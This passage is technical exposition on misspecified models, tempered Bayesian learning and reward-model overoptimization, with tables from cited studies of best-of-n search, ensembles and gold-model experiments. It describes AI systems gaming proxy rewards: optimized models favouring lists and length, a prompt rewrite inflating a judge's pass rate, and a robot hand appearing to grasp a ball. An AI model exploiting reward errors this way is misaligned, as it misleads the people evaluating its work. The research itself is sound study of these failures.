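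Let Δ₁ be the average change in the log odds of model 1 against model 2 when the learner takes option 1, and Δ₂ the same for option 2. In the restaurant example, Δ₁ = 1.2 and Δ₂ = −0.4. If the models recommend different options, the signs of Δ₁ and Δ₂ determine what happens in the long run. The table uses the two models above and the true averages from the simulations by Dai and colleagues.

| Regime | Condition | True averages | Δ₁ and Δ₂ | Long-run regret per round |
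|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-confirming | Δ₁ > 0 > Δ₂ | 0.6 and 0.2 | 1.2 and −0.4 | 0 or 0.4 |
| Uniform dominance | Same sign | 0.7 and −0.7 | 1.4 and 1.4 | 0 |
| Self-defeating | Δ₁ < 0 < Δ₂ | −0.2 and −0.6 | −0.4 and 1.2 | 0.1 |

In the *self-confirming* regime, each model gains support from the option it recommends. The learner eventually becomes certain of one model, and chance outcomes early on help determine which. If model 1 has probability p, its log odds change on average by 1.2p − 0.4(1 − p), so they tend to rise when p is above one-quarter and fall when it is below. An appendix to the paper gives this balance point as the probability that the learner becomes certain of model 1. That can't be right in general, because the paper's theorem makes this probability depend on the starting belief.

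Under *uniform dominance*, one model fits better whichever option the learner takes, and the learner becomes certain of it. The regret is zero only if this model also predicts a higher average for the better option. Suppose the true averages are 0.5 and 1.5, model 1 predicts 1 and 0.5, and model 2 predicts −1 and 3. Model 1 is closer to the truth for both options, so the learner becomes certain of it and chooses option 1, with a regret of 1 in every round.

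In the *self-defeating* regime, each model loses support when the learner follows it. Suppose the true averages are −0.2 for option 1 and −0.6 for option 2. Each choice of option 1, the better choice under model 1, then shifts the log odds toward model 2 by 0.4 on average, and each choice of option 2, the better choice under model 2, shifts them toward model 1 by 1.2. The belief swings between the models forever. Because the log odds keep returning to the middle, these shifts must cancel in the long run, so the learner takes option 1 about 75% of the time (0.4 × 0.75 = 1.2 × 0.25). The other 25% of choices earn 0.4 less on average, which gives an average regret of 0.1.

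If both models recommend the same option, the learner always takes it. The regret is zero if that option is the better one and the full gap between the options if it is not.

Dai and colleagues apply this to a firm that chooses between two prices. The firm is unsure how high demand is overall and is wrong about how strongly customers react to price. If it underestimates their reaction, sales at the high price can be lower than either of its models predicts, which leads it to favor the low-demand model and lower the price. Sales at the low price can then be higher than either model predicts, which leads it to raise the price again. The firm may go back and forth forever even though demand never changes. If it overestimates the reaction, it settles on one price, possibly the wrong one.

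With more models, endless switching among all of them becomes unlikely. If the average evidence for each model under each recommended option is random and symmetric around zero, the probability that m models can balance one another is 2¹⁻ᵐ, or about 0.2% for ten models. The learner then usually discards some models and may keep switching among the rest. Dai (2025), an earlier working paper also titled *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, shows that the learner discards, exponentially fast, any model that some other model beats by a clear margin under every action. In one simulation, the learner fitted quadratic curves to a reward that was quadratic except for a drop around its peak. The most probable parameters never settled on a single value, and the average regret did not fall to zero.

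Tempering doesn't change the regime. A fixed learning rate η multiplies every change in the log odds by η, so Δ₁ and Δ₂ keep their signs. In the self-defeating example, tempering doesn't change the long-run regret either, because the ratio of Δ₁ to Δ₂ stays the same.

In the self-confirming regime, however, tempering can change which model wins. Each outcome moves the belief less, so early luck matters less and the starting belief matters more. If the diner starts with equal belief in both models, model 1 wins roughly three times in four with η = 1 and more than nine times in ten with η = 0.1. If model 1 starts with a probability of 10%, the same reduction in η lowers its chance of winning from about a half to about one in six. Tempering therefore helps a learner that starts on the right side of the balance point and harms one that starts on the wrong side.

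### Tempering inside a search

Tempering has a clearer purpose in *Bayesian optimization*, where a learner searches for the highest point of an unknown function by evaluating it one point at a time. The usual model is a *Gaussian process*, which treats the function's values at all points as jointly normal. A formula called the kernel sets how closely the values at nearby points are related. One rule for choosing the next point, *probability of improvement*, selects the point most likely to beat the current best prediction. Another, *expected improvement*, also accounts for the size of the improvement.

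Such a search collects most of its data near the points that already look good, and Li and Luo worry about misplaced confidence there. They target three causes: a kernel with the wrong smoothness or scale, wrong assumptions about the noise, and repeated refitting to data bunched in a few places. Tempering amounts to raising the assumed noise variance from σ² to σ²/η, as with the restaurant reviews.

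Their main theorem limits the total regret over T evaluations when η is fixed. Up to a constant, the limit is

κ · √T · [ √(A·γ·η/ℓ) + B·√(γ/ℓ) ].

The symbols have these meanings:

- γ is the most information that T evaluations could provide about the function under the tempered model.
- A is γ plus two allowances, one for learning the kernel's settings and one for the small probability that the limit fails.
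- ℓ = ln(1 + η/σ²) measures the information in a single evaluation.
- B limits how complicated the true function is, as measured by the kernel.
- κ depends on the rule for picking the next point.

The first term in the brackets comes from noise, and it shrinks as η is lowered because A, γ and η/ℓ fall and κ never rises. The second term would remain even if the evaluations contained no noise, because a tempered model pulls its predictions towards the prior. Lowering η reduces both γ and ℓ, so the ratio γ/ℓ need not fall. The ratio never exceeds T/2 but approaches it as η goes to zero, so the second term, multiplied by √T, approaches B·T/√2. A bound proportional to T allows the learner to do as badly in the last evaluation as in the first, as one would expect of a model that ignores its data.

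The theorem supports some tempering when noise is the main problem, but it gives only an upper bound on regret, and a smaller bound does not prove smaller regret. It also assumes that every kernel considered can represent the true function, so it doesn't cover models that can't. For a correctly specified linear model, Li and Luo find that tempering gives no gain in the worst case, because a larger factor elsewhere cancels the benefit of lower noise.

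The paper's toy example uses a function with several peaks, the two highest reaching 0.929, and each evaluation adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Three searches start from the same five points and use probability of improvement. By iteration 10, the best observed value was 0.968 with η = 0.1, 0.819 with η = 0.5 and 0.817 with η = 1. The 0.968 exceeds the function's true maximum because it includes noise, which is a small case of the optimizer's curse. The search with η = 0.1 had still found the region of the highest peak, which the other two had missed.

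These results come from one run per setting, and the ordering of the settings is not stable. In a variant with slightly heavier-tailed noise, the searches with η = 0.1 and η = 1 both reached about 0.98, while the search with η = 0.5 reached only 0.77.

For their larger experiments, Li and Luo adjust η during the search by comparing the model's errors with the errors it expected:

η = √[ (average model variance + σ²) / (average model variance + average squared error) ],

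with a maximum of 1. The error here is the difference between an outcome and the model's prediction before seeing it. If the model has become certain but remains wrong by an amount equal to the noise's standard deviation, η settles at about 0.71. Unlike methods that use held-out data, this rule measures errors at the points the search has picked. The theorem does not cover it, because η changes with the data.

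They tested the rule on 61 benchmark problems, with five runs per problem and setting. The table shows how many problems tempering did better or worse on than η = 1, leaving out ties. *Squared improvement* is a third rule, which gives even more weight to large gains. The noise had a standard deviation of 2 in the first four rows and 0.01 in the last.

| Noise | Probability of improvement | Expected improvement | Squared improvement |
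|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 31–25 | 39–17 | 28–28 |
| Mixture of two normals | 35–25 | 37–22 | 34–24 |
| Stronger near the optimum | 25–33 | 36–18 | 31–26 |
| Heavy-tailed | 31–26 | 28–31 | 31–27 |
| Normal, very low | 38–23 | 33–28 | 22–39 |

Many of these differences are small enough that they could be due to chance. Tempering most clearly helps expected improvement, and most clearly hurts squared improvement when noise is very low. Li and Luo suggest that squared improvement already explores a lot, and that tempering makes it explore too much.

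A test on magnetic alloys gave a similar pattern. After 30 evaluations, tempering had raised the average best signal from 6.21 to 7.26 with expected improvement, but lowered it from 7.44 to 6.77 with squared improvement and from 6.54 to 6.11 with an entropy-based rule. The "true" function was itself a Gaussian process fitted to 278 real measurements, so the test provides little evidence about models of the wrong form.

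### What feedback corrects

The five options from the first example show which errors feedback removes. With the uneven proxy, D has the highest score, 12. Suppose a diner can return as often as they like and replaces an option's score with its true value after one visit. The diner tries D, finds that it is worth 6, and next tries A, which has a score of 11. A is worth 10, which is higher than any remaining score, so the diner keeps choosing it. Because of the error at D, the diner gets 4 points less than A would have given, but only on the first visit.

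Suppose the proxy had instead given A a score of 8. After D, the diner would try B and C, which both score 9, and settle on B, which is worth 9. Because A's score is lower than B's value, the diner never visits A and loses one point on every later visit. As with misspecified linear bandits, feedback reveals overrated options but not underrated ones. Keeping the model uncertain makes a visit to A more likely, which is the best argument for tempering in a repeated search.

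Feedback works less well when a model of the wrong form connects the options. In the peaked-line example, the analyst starts with 100 past treatments spread evenly over the range and picks t = 1. If the analyst tries it m times, gets an outcome of 0 each time and refits the line, the slope becomes

0.95 · 33.3/(33.3 + m).

This is 0.24 after 100 failures and 0.03 after 1,000. The prediction at t = 1 becomes nearly correct, but the slope stays positive, so t = 1 still has the highest score and the analyst never tries the peak at 0.9. Feedback helps if the analyst also has a safe alternative worth 0.5, because the prediction falls below 0.5 after about 30 failures. Tempering barely changes the number of failures needed, since it discounts the new failures as much as the misleading old data.

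Feedback on a bad option also comes only after a loss. In the one-in-a-million example, a search through a million options includes on average one overrated option, worth about −95. A chooser who survives trying it can discard it and take the next highest-scoring option, which is accurately scored and worth about 4.6. It then takes about 21 uses of the second option to make up for the first. If each search draws a million new options, discarding one bad option doesn't improve the next search unless the model also learns what made that option bad.

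Regret guarantees for repeated choice offer little protection to someone who chooses only once, or whose first mistake is irreversible, because there are no later rounds in which to recover the loss. The average regret over T rounds can tend to zero as T grows even after an arbitrarily large finite loss in the first round.

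## Which kind of error do optimized reward models show?

Reward models are proxies whose errors researchers can measure while they optimize. To train one, a developer shows people pairs of answers to the same prompt, records which answer they prefer, and fits a model whose scores predict their choices. Under the usual assumption, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ is

1 / (1 + exp(U(y′) − U(y))).

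Best-of-n search and reinforcement learning favor answers that the reward model scores highly. Experiments have found errors that shrink as the reward model is trained on more comparisons, and errors that groups of reward models share. The most common experimental design can detect only some of these errors.

### Gold models

Asking people to judge thousands of optimized answers is expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced them with a large reward model, the *gold model*, and treated its scores as the true value. The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labeled pairs of answers, and proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then optimized the proxy score and recorded how the gold score changed.

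They measured search power by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial language model. The average gain in gold score followed these formulas:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data. In both formulas, the gold score rises to a peak and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using searches with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4's judgments replace the gold score.

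If independent normal noise had been the only error, the gold score would have kept rising with the proxy score. It fell instead, so Gao and colleagues attribute most of β to extremal Goodhart. They associate α with regressional Goodhart. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early. It did not raise the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warn that this may depend on the training settings.

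### How much search a dataset supports

Proxies trained on more comparisons did better in these experiments, but Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one. In their model, the gold rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the average gain is at most

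σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K is the σ√(2K) bound again, and the other part follows from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward is the average. The chooser can therefore do no better than the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is roughly √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the average. Aouad and colleagues also show that comparing every pair in a set of about √(2M) answers comes within a constant factor of this limit.

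The formula suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM), so for best-of-n, n can grow roughly in proportion to the dataset. The gain grows far more slowly, because doubling the limit set by the data requires raising 2pM to about its fourth power.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they tried searches up to best-of-8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the peak gain in gold score. With noiseless labels, a curve of the form a + b√(ln M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks. For the smallest proxy with best-of-n, it explained 99.2%, while a curve in √M explained 80.3% and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. A curve in ln M explained 99.0%, because √(ln M) is almost a linear function of ln M over this range. The square root did better in tests on the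 two larger proxies. The fit was only slightly worse when a third of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking.

The formula gives the best achievable gain, so its curve levels off, whereas the curves of Gao and colleagues fall. In the proof, the proxy is the correct posterior mean of the gold reward, but a trained reward model may not be.

These results show that part of a reward model's error comes from limited data, and that more data allow a stronger search. To see what the design leaves out, let G(x) be the gold score. Then

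U(x) − V(x) = [U(x) − G(x)] + [G(x) − V(x)].

More labels from the gold model can reduce only the first bracket. The experiment can't measure the second because it treats the gold score as the truth. If the gold model and the proxy both give high scores to long answers that people don't want, the experiment records no error. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their work.

The fixed bias of a reward model can be large. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models and language model judges for biases towards features such as length, structure and jargon. The models' preferences conflicted with those of the human majority in 39.4% of the evaluations. The tests targeted suspected biases, so this figure doesn't give the rate of conflict on ordinary answers. The study also found matching imbalances in the human preference data used for training. More data with the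 same imbalances would reinforce these biases.

### Rare errors and common errors

Even among fixed errors, the effect of a search depends on how common the overrated answers are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) illustrates this with an exact calculation for a language model that can produce only five outputs.

| Output | Probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
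|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | **0.90** |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | **0.92** | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | **1.00** | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. The next table gives the average true reward of the output that best-of-n selects.

| n | True reward with proxy A | True reward with proxy B |
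|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| 100 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | 0.00 |

With proxy A, a moderate search mostly finds output c, which is good, and stronger searches find d and then e. With proxy B, every increase in n makes output a, which is worthless, more likely.

Staying near the reference distribution doesn't help with proxy B. A search that always returns output a has a KL divergence of only ln 2, or 0.69 nats, from the reference, because half of all outputs were already a. The best search with proxy A, at n = 8, has a divergence of 1.11 nats. A KL limit loose enough to allow the best result with proxy A would therefore also allow the worst result with proxy B. Wahi finds the same pattern for soft optimization, where the true reward peaks at about 0.67 with proxy A and falls from the start with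 proxy B.

Ordinary testing, by contrast, detects proxy B's errors more easily than proxy A's. On randomly drawn outputs, proxy B's scores are 0.44 too high on average, which a small test would reveal. Proxy A's average error is only −0.01, so its errors, like the one-in-a-million error, could go unnoticed until a search finds them.

### Reading the top of the ranking

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, turn this into a test for real reward models. Let Q(u) be the average true value of answers whose score is higher than a share u of all the answers to the same prompt. The average true value of the best-of-n winner is then

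∫₀¹ Q(u) · n·uⁿ⁻¹ du.

At n = 64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores, so accuracy among the other 99% matters much less. Gui and colleagues prove that the best-of-n curve can't have more turning points than Q. If Q never falls, a larger search never hurts. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, the best-of-n curve either does the same or falls from the start. Best-of-n depends only on how the scores rank the answers, so rescaling the scores changes nothing.

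Their measure, *tail excess*, is the average true value of the top-ranked answers minus the average for all answers. They calculated it for 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using public sets of 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the tail excess for the top four answers was negative, so those answers were correct less often than a random pick.

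Optimized reward models show both of Wahi's patterns. With Eurus-RM-7B, correctness peaked at n = 2 and fell 5.9 percentage points by n = 32 (95% interval 1.8 to 10.0), a weaker version of the pattern for proxy A. Correctness fell from the start with Starling-7B (by 16.5 points), InternLM2-7B (17.1) and Nemotron-340B (7.6), as it did with proxy B.

Gui and colleagues then used half of the prompts to choose a limit on n and the other half to test it. Across the six combinations, the limit raised correctness by 9.2 points compared with best-of-32. A softened form of best-of-n gained the same amount. The tail measure predicted well where a limit would help, with an AUC of 0.983. (AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one.) Plain ranking accuracy had an AUC of 0.972, and the difference between the two could be due to chance.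 The shape of the scores alone was a poor predictor. The spread of the top scores, which can be computed without knowing the correct answers, had an AUC of 0.355, which is worse than guessing.

This evidence is stronger than a gold-model experiment because a program checks the answers, which would expose a bias that two reward models share. But the evidence covers only tasks with checkable answers, and we can't tell from a set of 32 answers what happens in a larger search.

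A separate experiment on mathematics problems shows how easily errors can appear among the highest-scoring answers. When a Tulu reward model saw the answers without the questions, correctness peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. Most of that drop disappeared when the researchers hid the question but kept the usual chat format, so the unfamiliar format probably caused much of it.

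### Penalizing unusual answers

If the overrated answers are rare, a chooser can lower the scores of answers that look unusual. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) train a small network to predict a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers. The network predicts them poorly for unfamiliar answers, so they subtract a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. They call this method *caution*.

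They tested it with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and trained the small network only on answers to GSM8K problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at n = 512, with the peak over all n in brackets.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 71.5 (79.3) | 8.5 (11.5) | 1.7 (17.3) |
| Reward minus penalty | **81.1** (82.6) | 10.1 (12.3) | 11.0 (18.5) |
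| Penalty alone | 80.3 (81.3) | **11.9** (13.6) | **22.1** (22.9) |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K, which suggests that the reward model was overrating unusual answers. On the two harder sets, choosing the most ordinary answer regardless of its reward worked best, and in a large search, choosing by reward gave worse results than choosing without any guide.

Part of the gain may come from formatting. The penalty favors answers in the expected format, and these may be correct more often for reasons unrelated to the reward model's errors. In one of the paper's examples, the answer the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was wrong and also lacked the required final line. Accuracy also depends on the penalty's weight. On GSM8K at n = 512, it ranged from 72.5% with a light penalty to 81.0% with a heavy one, and choosing the weight requires known correct answers.

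Penalizing unusual outputs would not help with proxy B, because the output that proxy overrates is the most ordinary one and would receive the lowest penalty.

### Do ensembles share their errors?

A chooser can also average the scores of several reward models, hoping that their errors cancel out. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this by pretraining five copies of a language model from scratch at each of three sizes. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set their initial parameters and the sample of text they saw. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size.

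The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data but scored optimized answers differently. Models from the same pretraining run as the one used to select the winning answers scored those answers higher than models from other runs did. Some of the error in the winners' scores was therefore specific to one pretraining run, and averaging over models from different runs reduced it. On a summarization task, answers selected with the largest single reward models beat the unoptimized model's answers 85.3% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles from one pretraining run and 90% for ensembles from different runs.

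Other errors remained because every member of the ensemble rewarded them. Eisenstein and colleagues found five such habits. For instance, about half of the answers contained lists after reinforcement learning for helpfulness, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when optimized for quality, but became shorter and less specific when optimized for factual accuracy.

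*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that the true reward approaches its optimum at a rate of 1/√n as an ensemble of n unbiased reward models grows. It also proves that if the models share a bias, the ensemble converges to the policy that is best for the biased average.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, measure the overlap. If J judges have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is what one would get from

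J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In their tests, four judges were worth about 1.5 independent ones. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.56, at which even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The overlap may be smaller than it looks, because they measured errors against another reward model, and any mistake by that model counts as an error shared by all four judges.

As with the five ratings sites, we can't detect a shared error from disagreement between the judges. If we add some amount h(x) to the true value of every answer x and subtract it from every judge's error, all the scores stay the same, so we can't distinguish the two cases from the scores alone. Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting such an error requires outside information or further assumptions.

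They also compared an ensemble of five judges with single judges in choosing among 32 answers to mathematics problems. The ensemble reduced how much the winner's quality was overestimated by 0.107, on a scale where a correct answer counts as 1, but raised the share of correct winners by only 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The answers came from a small model that was right only 3% of the time, so there was little to gain from choosing better. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained against an ensemble of judges at first became more accurate on GSM8K. With longer training, its accuracy fell while the score the ensemble gave it kept rising.

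### How to tell the errors apart

A developer who suspects that a reward model is inaccurate can start by having people judge both the winners and a random sample of answers. If the scores are accurate for the random answers but too high for the winners, the search has selected the error, as with proxy A. If many random answers are overrated too, the error is common and can act like proxy B's, unless it is equal for all answers.

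Once people have found that the winners are overrated, further tests can help to locate the cause.

| Test | The winners' scores fall | The winners' scores stay high |
|---|---|---|
| Train on more comparisons of the same kind | Limited data caused the error | The error is fixed or fades very slowly |
| Refit on a fresh sample of the same kind and size | Luck in the first sample or training run caused it | Both models share the error |
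| Refit on comparisons that include the winners | The old data didn't cover such answers | The labels are biased, or the model can't fit them |
| Score the winners with a different model family | The error is specific to one family or its training | Both families share the error |

More data can reduce a reward model's error so slowly that a developer who stops early could mistake the error for a permanent one. Gao and colleagues saw very little improvement below about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as much data helped, while making four passes over the same data did not. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Llama and Gemma, two families of language models. Those built on Llama leaned towards words about agency, such as personal achievement, and those built on Gemma towards words about communion, such as love and friendship. It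 took roughly 100,000 comparisons to reduce the difference, and one pair of models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000.

Refitting on a fresh sample has the same weakness as sample splitting under a fixed bias. Including the winners in the new comparisons is more informative. Gao and colleagues calculate the benefit for reinforcement learning in k rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same and each round covers a distance of d/k, the final gold score is

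d(α − β ln d + β ln k).

The gain from refitting is βd ln k. Refitting reduces the loss from β, which the paper links to extremal Goodhart, but doesn't change the part that depends on α. The paper does not test this prediction.

A different model family helps most if it was also trained on different preferences. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization when they judged optimized answers with PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, than with a large reward model that was. But disagreement between families doesn't show which one is right. Afrin and Shihab used two outside reward models as checks, and the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

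Testing on new prompts cannot replace testing with a different judge. Wahi describes an automatic prompt rewrite that raised the pass rate under one judge from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly. The system became no more precise at its task of identifying defects. The same judge could have shown the same apparent improvement on new prompts.

People can also share the error, especially if they judge the selected outputs the same way they judged the training data. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More people shown the same camera view would also have approved, but checking whether the hand had moved the ball would have exposed the error.
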